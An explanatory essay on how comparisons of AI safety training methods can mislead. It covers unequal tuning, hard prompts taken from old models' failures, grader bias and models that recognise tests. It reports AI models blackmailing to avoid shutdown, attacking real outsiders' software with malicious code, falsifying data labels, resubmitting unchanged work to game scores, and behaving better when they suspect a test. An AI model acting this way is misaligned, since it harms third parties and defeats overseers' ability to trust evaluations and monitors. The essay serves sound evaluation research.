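Anthropic has run experiments that start from one model and vary the training data. Its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets to find out what would stop this. They measured the average rate of misbehaviour across three scenarios, involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

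The rate was 22% before the extra training. The team first trained the model on about 10,000 examples much like the tests, in which an AI always resisted the temptation, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new answers with added instructions, such as to be transparent and respect rules, and removed the instructions before training. The new answers discussed the ethics of the situation more, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3%. With nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1%.

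Three million tokens (word fragments) from a very different dataset worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like examples. In the smaller dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, so the AI is never the one tempted. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. That step mattered, because in an ablation without it the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

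Kutasov and colleagues also ran automated audits that covered many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on the test-like examples brought no improvement on the audits, even though it had almost eliminated misbehaviour on the original tests. The model trained on advice had the best overall score. A comparison that changes only the data can therefore correctly show that the data caused an improvement and still mislead about how far the improvement extends.

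This is stronger evidence than Anthropic's results for its products. Claude Opus 4.5 had a misbehaviour rate of 0% on the original tests, but by then Anthropic had also improved other training data, reinforcement learning tasks and rewards. The team notes that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did train on test-like examples, misbehaves far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. That fits their conclusion, but the two products differ in other ways. Most experiments used Anthropic's small and mid-sized models, and the team warns that other labs' models may respond differently.

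Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports less encouraging results for a related idea. The experiment compared three copies of a model the size of o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well, another on the same number about AIs behaving badly, and the third on neither. All three then had the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, without any safety training.

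On questions close to the documents, the model trained on documents about good behaviour did best and the one trained on documents about bad behaviour did worst. On most of the chat tests, however, the two scored about the same, and both matched or beat the model trained on neither set. If OpenAI had left out the documents about bad behaviour, it might have concluded that good examples make a model better behaved. It now suspects that any documents on the subject may make alignment more salient to a model. On tests in which the models acted as agents, the three averages did not differ significantly.

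The blackmail test was an exception, where the documents about good behaviour helped, as they had at Anthropic. The two labs used different documents, models and further training, so their results don't contradict each other.

Scores on every chat test except blackmail also rose during the reinforcement learning, although none of that training was about safety. OpenAI found that this training had a larger effect than the documents. A lab that added both a safety method and more reasoning training to a new model could easily credit the safety method with improvements that came from the reasoning training.

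### Safety tests that track general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, had already found signs of this problem across the industry. They compared 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading comprehension. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of test scores that varied most across the models. This combination captured 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They ranked the models by capability and by their results on various safety tests, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

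| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| CrowS-Pairs | avoiding social stereotypes | 29% |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

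A new model can be expected to improve on ETHICS or TruthfulQA simply because it is more capable. As a reference point for the correlation between capability and scores on such benchmarks, Ren and colleagues cite the correlation of about 82% between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests meant to measure much the same thing. Presenting gains that come from greater capability as progress on safety is called "safetywashing".

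A negative correlation between capability and safety can also hide a training method's success. If more capable models tend to be more sycophantic, a new model that is only as sycophantic as its predecessor may have had better safety training, but comparing the two would show no progress.

These correlations don't prove that capability causes the safety scores, since developers of more capable models may also do more safety training. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones. Ren and colleagues also note that a low correlation doesn't make a test good.

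One of their findings shows how a score can work well for comparing methods and badly for comparing models. The Brier score is a common measure of calibration, or how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. In its simplest form, it is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time, while another is always 90% confident and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores differ:

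0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

0.9 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.09

Lower Brier scores are better, so one model can appear better calibrated than another when it is only more accurate. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between Brier scores and accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure that isolates calibration error. The Brier score can still be useful for comparing two calibration methods on a single model.

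### Results with and without filters

Filters can hide the effects of training. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should test models before adding any safety measures and again after adding all of them. The first test shows what the model could do if its protections failed, and the second shows whether they work. According to FAR.AI, as of early 2025 OpenAI had reported both sets of results for o1, Anthropic had reported only the results without safety measures for Claude 3.5, and Google had reported only the results with them for Gemini 1.5.

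To credit safety training in particular, a lab needs a third measurement, taken after the training but with the filters off. Two invented cases show why:

| | Violation rate, filters off | Violation rate, filters on |
|---|---|---|
| Case A, old model | 6% | 3% |
| Case A, new model | 6% | 1% |
| Case B, old model | 10% | 2% |
| Case B, new model | 4% | 2% |

In case A, users see violations fall by two thirds, but all of the improvement comes from a better filter. In case B, training cuts the model's own violations by 60%, but users see no change. This could happen if the training dealt mainly with blatant requests, which the filter already caught, and left the subtle ones that the filter misses. The results with filters on are the right ones for describing the product, but a lab that published only those would give its new training too much credit in case A and none in case B.

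## When the old method gets less tuning than the new one

Retraining the old method on the new starting model removes one unfair advantage, but the comparison is still unfair if the lab tunes the new method more carefully than the old one. Before training, researchers must choose many settings, called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, and the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. They usually try many combinations and keep the best, but they have much more reason to do this for a method they have just invented than for the one they hope to replace. Giving both methods identical settings, as Bai and colleagues did in the Constitutional AI comparison, doesn't solve the problem if those settings suit one method better.

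### How the best of 20 runs beats an equal method

Suppose the old and new methods are equally good. Each training run produces a model whose score on a safety test, where higher is better, follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. The lab trains the new method 20 times with different settings and reports the best result, but trains the old method only once. The best of 20 draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the new method appears to lead by

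1.87 × 2 ≈ 3.7 points

| Runs of the new method | Average lead over one run of the old method | Chance that the new method comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 50% |
| 5 | 2.3 points | 83% |
| 10 | 3.1 points | 91% |
| 20 | 3.7 points | 95% |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 99% |

If two training methods are equally good, but a lab keeps the best of 20 runs of the new one and does only one run of the old one, the old method has a 1 in 21 chance of scoring higher. Testing the two final models on more prompts wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the new model may really be better even though the method that produced it isn't.

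If the runs differ because of their settings, the chosen model really is about 3.7 points better, and customers benefit. But the old method would have gained just as much from 20 attempts, so the lead is not evidence that the new method is better. If the runs differ only because of luck in the test, the lead disappears when the lab tests the same models again. If settings and luck each account for half the variance, about half the lead, or 1.9 points, remains.

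Unequal tuning can also make the new method look worse than it is. A lab that has used RLHF for years knows roughly which settings work, while a new method may be far from its best on the first attempt. An earlier RLHF model used as the baseline has probably had plenty of tuning too, since the lab meant to sell it. The baseline is most likely to be undertuned when a team reruns the old method once, only for comparison.

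### Reporting the score against the tuning budget

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed a remedy for research on language processing in general. Researchers should report how good their best model would be, on average, after one trial, two trials and so on, up to the number they ran. This needs no extra training, because they already have the scores from their search. If the trials use randomly chosen settings, the estimate is

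expected best of n = sum over all scores v of v × [P(score ≤ v)ⁿ − P(score < v)ⁿ]

The part in square brackets is the probability that v is the highest of n scores. Suppose five trials score 70, 72, 74, 76 and 78. The expected best score is 74 after one trial, 75.6 after two and 77.2 after five. A baseline that had only one trial should therefore be compared with 74, not 78.

The formula's estimate is biased low because it treats the trials as if the same one could come up twice. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) points this out and derives an unbiased alternative. Averaging the better score from each of the ten pairs of different trials gives 76.0 instead of 75.6.

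Which method scores higher can depend on how many tuning trials each one gets. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 trials each of a simple statistical classifier and a neural network on judging the sentiment of sentences. The classifier had the higher expected accuracy with up to about 10 trials, and the network did better with more. They also re-examined a paper that had introduced a model and compared it with three others. Their random search needed about 20 trials to match the new model's published score, but only two to match the simplest baseline's. With many trials, all four models did substantially better than the paper had reported.

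A comparison with unequal tuning is still informative if the lightly tuned model wins, because giving it more tuning won't reverse the result. If the heavily tuned model wins, the cause could be the method, the tuning or both. A lab could therefore strengthen its case for a new safety method by tuning the old one more than the new one.

Readers need to know how much tuning each method got. In a random sample of 50 papers from a 2018 conference, Dodge and colleagues found that only 10% reported the number of tuning trials. They also warn that giving each method the same number of trials may still be unfair, because people who know a method well can start with a better range of settings.

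### A weak first stage makes the second look better

Effort also goes into training data. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) showed in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that poor data in an early stage of training can make a later stage look more useful than it is. They studied a version of RLAIF that was popular with developers of open models. In the first, supervised stage, a model learned to imitate answers from a "teacher" model. In the second, it learned from a "critic" model's choices between pairs of answers. Developers often used GPT-3.5 as the teacher and the stronger GPT-4 as the critic.

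Sharma and colleagues trained several open models on one set of prompts and varied the teacher, the model whose answers they learned to imitate. They scored each trained model by having GPT-4 compare that model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. With GPT-3.5 as the teacher, adding GPT-4's feedback generally raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points. But models that only imitated GPT-4's answers did as well or better. When GPT-4 provided both the answers and the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing. They found the same pattern with Claude in place of GPT-4.

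Most of the apparent benefit of AI feedback therefore came from using a stronger model, which developers could have done in the first stage. The test also favoured the feedback stage, because the same model, with the same instructions, chose the better answers in training and judged the results.

These experiments measured how well models follow instructions, not how safe they are. Sharma and colleagues also caution against applying the result to human feedback, because people may find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. But a lab could make the same mistake with safety training. If it adds a new stage to a model trained on outdated supervised examples, it should also check how much the model would improve with better examples alone.

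### What happened when researchers re-ran the baselines

Other researchers have since checked published comparisons against better baselines. The four studies below concern capabilities such as mathematics, summarising and following instructions rather than safety, but they are relevant because safety training uses the same kinds of algorithms.

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared eight algorithms, the best known being DPO, that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. They gave all eight the same supervised first stage and tried four learning rates with at least six values of beta, a setting that controls how strongly the preferences affect training.

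The original versions of two of the algorithms, ORPO and ASFT, had neither beta nor a separate supervised stage. The original ORPO had a win rate of 14.8% on an instruction-following test, compared with 23.4% for DPO. Adding a separate supervised stage raised ORPO's win rate to 24.1%. On a summarising task, tuning beta alone raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points. After tuning, seven of the eight algorithms had win rates between 90% and 93% on that task, and ASFT had 87%.

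Some differences remained after tuning. Four of the algorithms learn from the gap between a good answer and a bad one, while the other four push each answer's score up or down separately. On a harder test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the four that learn from the gap had win rates of 19.0% to 21.5%, compared with 13.5% to 17.3% for the rest. There are 70 ways to choose four algorithms from eight, so chance alone would put these four on top once in 70 times.

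A software fault can also weaken a baseline. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, looked at new methods that teach mathematical reasoning by mixing imitation with reinforcement learning, instead of doing one after the other as is standard. They found a fault in DeepSpeed, a widely used training program, that made each update ignore all but the first part of its batch of examples. This had weakened the imitation baselines in several papers but not the new methods, which ran on other software.

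Fixing this fault and a smaller one raised the imitation baseline's average score from 48.3% to 54.0%. The standard approach, which adds reinforcement learning after imitation, then averaged 57.0% on six mathematics tests, compared with 53.2% for the best published mixed method. On a Llama model, the standard approach led the best mixed method by 22.2 points. Limozin and colleagues also found that another paper had simply under-tuned its baseline, using a learning rate ten times lower than in similar work. Better settings cut the new method's lead over imitation alone from 7.6 points to 2.1.

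This can happen without bad faith. Researchers go looking for a fault that lowers the new method's score, but one that lowers the baseline's score can go unnoticed because it makes the experiment seem to have worked.

Even a well-trained baseline can score poorly if researchers test it badly. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested models on mathematics tests, two of which have only 30 and 40 questions. When the team repeated a test on the same model, the scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, so they averaged ten runs on the small tests. They also chose the best settings for generating answers separately for each model.

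One of the starting models in the retest, a small model from DeepSeek, averaged 28.7% on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. If this model were tested 20 times without further training, its best score would be expected to be about 9 points above its average. The Open-RS developers had trained the model with reinforcement learning and reported gains of 10–15% on several tests. In the retest, their three versions scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on the AIME, and none was significantly better than the original. Most other attempts to improve the model also produced no convincing gains.

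The exception was DeepScaleR, which scored 37.0% and improved significantly across the tests. Even against better baselines, reinforcement learning also helped models that had not already learned to reason from a stronger model. For example, a method called Oat-Zero raised a Qwen model's score on a 500-question test from 64.3% to 79.4%.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu used scores from this retest and from official releases to check seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning in 2025. Most of the papers reported starting scores that were much too low. One reported that even random rewards raised the same Qwen model's score by 21.4 points, from about 49%. The gain would be only about 6 points if measured from the 64.3% that Hochlehnert and colleagues found. The low starting scores probably came from ordinary mistakes, such as failing to recognise correct answers in an unexpected format or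 setting too short a limit on the length of answers.

However, Chandak and colleagues compared scores from different test setups. A better setup might have raised the trained models' scores too, and the team knew of no released copies of those models to test. The analysis is a good reason to distrust the reported gains, but it doesn't prove there were none.

### A baseline of 28 researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) took much more care with their baseline in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which does concern safety. Teams of AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. For each failure, the agents tried to improve the model on three to five tests at once. The researchers disqualified any method that significantly reduced the model's general ability.

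Beating the untreated models would have shown only that the methods had some effect, so Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in technical AI safety, all of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea to specify a training method, under the same rules as the agents and with a list of the tests. A second expert reviewed each proposal. The team then trained models using 30 of these ideas, which covered seven of the failures, with three random seeds for each idea.

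The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the agents did far more tuning. Their result was the best of roughly 150 methods, and they could learn from every score, while the researchers contributed about four ideas per failure and couldn't revise them. If all the ideas had come independently from the same bell curve, the best of 150 would have beaten the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the best of so many noisy scores inflates the agents' result, and they don't treat it as a direct comparison. In 26 of the 39 cases of cheating that the team caught, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a luckier score.

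Another experiment in the study had more equal budgets. The team started 30 searches from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. For the same number of attempts, the two sets of searches did about equally well. This suggests that the agents didn't need a human starting point, though those given a human idea were free to abandon it.

The study doesn't show whether the researchers would have won if they had also made 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues note that people at the leading labs might have done better with more time and resources. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of good ideas from that of persistence. Testing that would require tuning one standard method 150 times and seeing how close it came to the winning result.

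The check on general ability could also miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell with all ten of the methods the agents chose, in some cases by about that much.

In a further test, more effort had gone into the old method than the new one. The team had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training, and compared the results with the released model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, against 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 came close with only about 2,400 training examples, but it had used scores on this same audit to choose the best version.

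## Tests that favour the newer model

A test that suits one of the resulting models better can make a comparison of two training methods unfair, even when both methods start from the same model and get equal tuning. Tests that compare a new model with its predecessor tend to favour the new one. Developers often collect hard prompts from older models' mistakes, their graders may miss more of the new model's mistakes, and newer models may more readily classify a prompt as a test.

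### Prompts that the old model got wrong

Suppose two models are equally unsafe, but partly on different prompts. Each breaks policy 80% of the time on prompts that are hard for it and never on the rest:

| Prompts | Share of all prompts | Old model's violation rate | New model's violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for both models | 5% | 80% | 80% |
| Hard only for the old model | 5% | 80% | 0% |
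| Hard only for the new model | 5% | 0% | 80% |
| All others | 85% | 0% | 0% |

Across all prompts, each model has a violation rate of 8%:

0.05 × 80% + 0.05 × 80% = 8%

Now the lab builds a harder test from the prompts on which the old model broke policy. Half of these are hard for both models and half are hard only for the old one. When the lab runs both models on this test, the old model breaks policy 80% of the time again, but the new model's rate is

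0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 0% = 40%

If a lab tests both models on prompts collected from the old model's failures, the old model might produce violations on 80% of them and the new one on 40%. Violations would seem to have halved, although users are no safer. If the lab had collected the new model's failures instead, the two rates would have been reversed. Adding more prompts collected the same way wouldn't help, because the gap comes from how the lab chose them.

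Without the re-run, the gap would be even larger, because the old model's violation rate on prompts it had already failed would be 100% by definition. Running it again lowers the rate to 80%, because it had failed some of those prompts by chance. But a re-run can't restore the missing prompts that only the new model fails.

Because those prompts are missing, the test can also hide a decline in safety. Suppose 10% of all prompts, instead of 5%, are hard only for the new model. Its overall violation rate is then 12%, which is 50% higher than the old model's, but its violation rate on the test is still only 40%, compared with 80% for the old model.

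Labs also train new models on the failures they collect. This is sensible and can bring real improvement, but a test drawn from the same collection will exaggerate it. Suppose the lab trains the new model on half of the collected prompts, and the model then breaks policy on only 20% of the prompts that used to be hard for both models. Its overall rate falls from 8% to 5%, a cut of three eighths. On the other half of the collected prompts, which it has never seen, its rate is 10% against the old model's 80%, a cut of seven eighths. If the lab tests on the same prompts it trained on, the result may show only that the model has learned those answers. In experiments at Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues found that training on examples much like the tests nearly eliminated misbehaviour on those tests but brought no improvement on broader audits.

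Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how tests of language understanding can favour some models over others. They took four standard tests and automatically removed the questions that were easy for one model, the "adversary". They repeated this with 18 adversaries and scored 18 models on the filtered tests, which were harder for nearly all of them. On one test, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but after filtering with the strongest adversary none scored above 45%, only slightly better than guessing.

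Phang and colleagues found that filtering a test with a model hurt that model most. Nearly every model fell several places in the ranking on the test filtered with it, and none rose. The researchers trained the copy they scored separately from the copy they used for filtering, so the two shared only a pretrained network. A new product built on its predecessor's pretrained network may therefore share much of the disadvantage, while one built on a new network would share less.

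The filtered tests also contained more questions whose answers human annotators had disagreed on, so the rankings came to depend on the most disputed cases. Tests written to fool a specific model showed a similar pattern. In two rounds of one such test, most models did about as well as guessing, and the targeted model did markedly worse. Phang and colleagues had too few tests of this kind to draw a firm conclusion. None of their tests concerned safety, and today's chatbots are very different from the models they used, but the bias requires only that two models fail on different prompts.

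### How OpenAI chooses its hard cases

Developers have good reason to look for hard cases. If a model breaks policy on one ordinary prompt in 1,000, a test of 1,000 such prompts will find about one violation, which is too few to compare models. OpenAI's existing models were already close to the maximum on its older tests, so it introduced its Production Benchmarks, built from ChatGPT conversations that those models were handling badly. On sensitive subjects, the tests are typically very long conversations in which a past model has already misbehaved, and the model under test has to continue from that point.

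GPT-6 Astra matched or beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across these tests. OpenAI says only that the cases came from "existing models", so it is hard to tell how much of Astra's lead comes from how they were selected. The selection could strongly favour Astra if many of the cases were Sol's own failures, but it may have helped both models if the cases came from much older ones.

A newer model can still lose on a test that favours it. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than GPT-5 Thinking on harassment, hateful language and sexual content. This loss is more convincing than a win would have been, because the test probably favours the newer model.

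OpenAI also compared some of the GPT-5.1 results with live measurements from a small trial on users. On emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the Production Benchmarks but better in live use, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in the live result. Both results may be right, since a model can improve in ordinary conversations and get worse in extreme ones. But anyone who used the benchmark to predict what most users would experience would have expected a decline instead of an improvement.

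The selection is most obvious in OpenAI's test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Attacker models wrote a fixed set of prompts to defeat GPT models. Astra refused most of them, while GPT-5.5 and Sol refused fewer. OpenAI says this is expected because the attackers designed the prompts to jailbreak earlier models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. Those prompts test whether Astra can resist more than the attacks it trained on, but they don't make the test equally hard for the older models.

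OpenAI's other jailbreak test is fairer. The attackers converse with the model being tested and adjust to its answers, so each model faces attacks tailored to it. OpenAI also kept these attackers out of training. Astra still did better than the earlier models, and this result is the stronger evidence that it is harder to trick.

A test of factual errors favours the newer model in the same way as the fixed jailbreaks. OpenAI used conversations in which users of its earlier models had flagged a mistake, and one of the two measures was whether the new model repeated that mistake. Astra was much less likely to do so than Sol. Astra also made fewer errors of any kind, which is the more useful result, although it also comes from conversations where earlier models had gone wrong.

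### Graders that miss the new model's faults

A language model used as a grader may favour answers that resemble its own, a bias known as self-preference. This is a particular worry when a lab compares its models with a rival's. When a lab compares two of its own, the grader may favour both, and much of the bias cancels out. The remaining bias favours whichever model the grader resembles more. If two models are equally good, but the grader picks the newer model's answers 60% of the time because they are closer to its own style, the newer model will score about 70 Elo points higher. If the grader is an older model, the bias may help the predecessor instead.

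A new model is especially likely to score well if the grader also helped train it, as GPT-4 did in Sharma and colleagues' experiments. A high score then doesn't show whether anyone else would prefer the model's answers.

Human reviewers are the obvious check on AI graders, and OpenAI used them in 2025 when it compared refusal training with safe completions. AI graders don't always exaggerate gains. In the *Safe RLHF* comparison, for example, GPT-4's ratings showed a smaller gain in helpfulness than human ratings did. But neither comparison isolates self-preference. To do that, a lab would have to give the same answers to graders from several model families and see whether each one favoured answers from its own family.

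A grader can also make the newer model look safer by missing a larger share of its violations. Suppose two models each break policy on 4% of prompts, and the grader misses 10% of the old model's violations and 40% of the new one's. The measured rates are then 3.6% and 2.4%, so the new model appears to break policy a third less often.

OpenAI's largest comparison of Astra with Sol could have this problem. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) cites it as evidence that Astra is "better aligned" than Sol. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks its employees had given Codex, its coding agent, and had each model produce the next turn while another AI model simulated the software tools' responses. An AI monitor then checked the turns for serious misconduct, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged 73 of Sol's turns and 34 of Astra's, a fall of 53% that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

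However, OpenAI judged misconduct by reading the models' chains of thought, and it reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. The two models could have behaved equally badly if the monitor detected Astra's misconduct a little under half as often as Sol's, though that would be a large drop in detection. OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor can often recognise highly destructive actions without reading the reasoning, so such a drop is less plausible for the most blatant cases. Subtler misconduct is harder to judge from actions alone.

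### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is probably testing it. It can make a new model look safer than an old one with exactly the same habits. Suppose both models misbehave in 5% of runs when they suspect a test and in 30% when they don't. The old model suspects a test in 10% of runs and the new one in 90%:

old model: 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 30% = 27.5%

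new model: 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%

The test shows a fall of nearly three quarters. In real use, if neither model suspects anything, both misbehave 30% of the time.

Several newer models have been more likely than their predecessors to suspect that they are being tested. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 4.5 far better than earlier models at recognising tests, and that the later Mythos Preview seemed more aware of being tested than Claude Opus 4.6. When a model reasons about how it will be graded on a test, OpenAI suggests treating that test much like one whose questions the model saw in training.

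The UK AI Security Institute met this problem when it investigated an incident from July 2026. During one of the institute's cybersecurity exercises, which had live internet access, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project run by a real person unconnected to the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute replayed the situation in a simulation. It gave each model a summary of the work so far, with up to 16 added clarifications that the project's maintainer was a real outsider and the internet connection was real, and then let the model continue.

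Even with all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When the researchers asked it directly, it usually said attacking would harm a real person. Several other models, including Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, showed the same contradiction. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. After reading its reasoning, the researchers thought part of its improvement over earlier Claude models might come from suspecting that its alignment was being tested.

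Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 invented exercises in which an attack on an outsider was possible but out of bounds. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
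| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Every Claude model released after Mythos 5 did far better than Mythos 5 did. But Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. They were also better at identifying the purpose of the exercise when the researchers asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that they could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment rather than greater awareness of being tested.

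The reasons models gave for holding back add a little information. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds, while Mythos 5 mostly gave up because of practical obstacles. A real improvement would look like this, but a model that suspected an alignment test might write the same thing. GPT-5.5 also mostly cited practical obstacles, so its score of 0% is weak evidence of what it would do if an attack were easier.

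The grader could also have biased these results. Claude Opus 5 ran the simulated exercises and classified what the models did, including in its own runs. It doesn't seem to have favoured Claude models in general, since it gave one of them the worst score, but the table can't rule out leniency towards Opus 5 itself and the models most closely related to it.

Mythos 5.1 did much worse in another test. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of the model's runs in a simulation, down from roughly 80% for an earlier Mythos model. The UK institute also found an improvement, but its rate for Mythos 5.1 was 0.3%, about a hundred times lower than Anthropic's, so that figure is not a general estimate of how often the model would do something similar.

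### Two tests that disagree about Astra

Suspicion can also make a model behave worse, because a model that believes its targets are imaginary may see no harm in attacking them. In 89% of runs in the UK exercises, Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for Sol. Astra might have held back if it had believed the targets were real.

Sol did worse than Astra in OpenAI's own test of similar behaviour, but better in the UK exercises. After its agents broke into another organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from that test and added a tempting shortcut outside the permitted target. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. In the UK exercises, Astra tried to deliver malicious code more than four times as often as Sol.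 The institute's earlier report, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), also found higher rates of forbidden actions for Astra than for Sol.

OpenAI designed its test after seeing its agents fail in this kind of situation, so the choice of scenario may favour a newer model even if that model was not trained on the test. OpenAI says it did not build training tasks to match the test, although its training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions elsewhere. OpenAI's test and the UK test also differ in what they offer the model and in how convincing the surroundings are. A reader who saw only OpenAI's result would conclude that Astra was much better than Sol at staying within its instructions, and one who saw only the UK result would conclude the opposite.

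Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking misconduct seriously even when a model thinks its surroundings are simulated. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and attacked them. A model that behaves badly whenever it believes its surroundings are simulated will be dangerous if that belief is sometimes wrong. The researchers found that Mythos 5 often reached this belief through poor reasoning. For example, it took signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence that the maintainer was an AI. The clearly invalid arguments the researchers found all supported going ahead.

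### Could awareness explain the whole improvement?

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, also found a large gap between Astra and Sol. In a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, described in OpenAI's system card, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) and Sol in 36 of 100. Sol's figure has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference.

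Apollo also found that Astra often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. It did so in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the highest. Apollo had compared Astra's misconduct with Sol's, but could not compare their awareness of being tested because it had no access to Sol's chain of thought. Given Astra's high awareness and only three days of testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

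A rough calculation shows how much awareness would have to explain. Suppose Astra is really no better than Sol. It falsifies labels 36% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. For its overall rate to be 0.17%, it would have to suspect a test in 99.5% of runs:

1 − 0.17 / 36 ≈ 0.995

If Astra suspected a test in only 50.6% of runs, it would still falsify labels in about 18%, roughly a hundred times as often as it did. Astra's written suspicions so can't explain the whole drop, unless they were far more common on this task than in Apollo's samples generally. Either Astra also suspected a test in nearly all the other runs without writing it down, or it really is less inclined to falsify data in this situation.

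A model could realistically suspect that it is being tested without writing this in its chain of thought. OpenAI found that Astra had more control than Sol over what appears in its chain of thought. Anthropic found that Mythos privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of one set of transcripts, and more often in some of the scenarios that matter most for safety, as cited in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Even if the drop does reflect better behaviour, the improvement may be limited to tasks like this one.

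### Separating awareness from better behaviour

One approach is to leave out the runs in which a model mentions a possible test. OpenAI did this with its Codex simulation, where Astra showed signs of awareness in 9.6% of runs and Sol in 2.8%. On the tasks where neither model showed any, Astra had about 57% fewer flags for serious misconduct than Sol, compared with 53% fewer overall. So the suspicions that appeared in the models' reasoning do not explain Astra's lead. The Codex result is stronger than Apollo's in this respect, although the method keeps any runs in which a model suspected a test without saying so.

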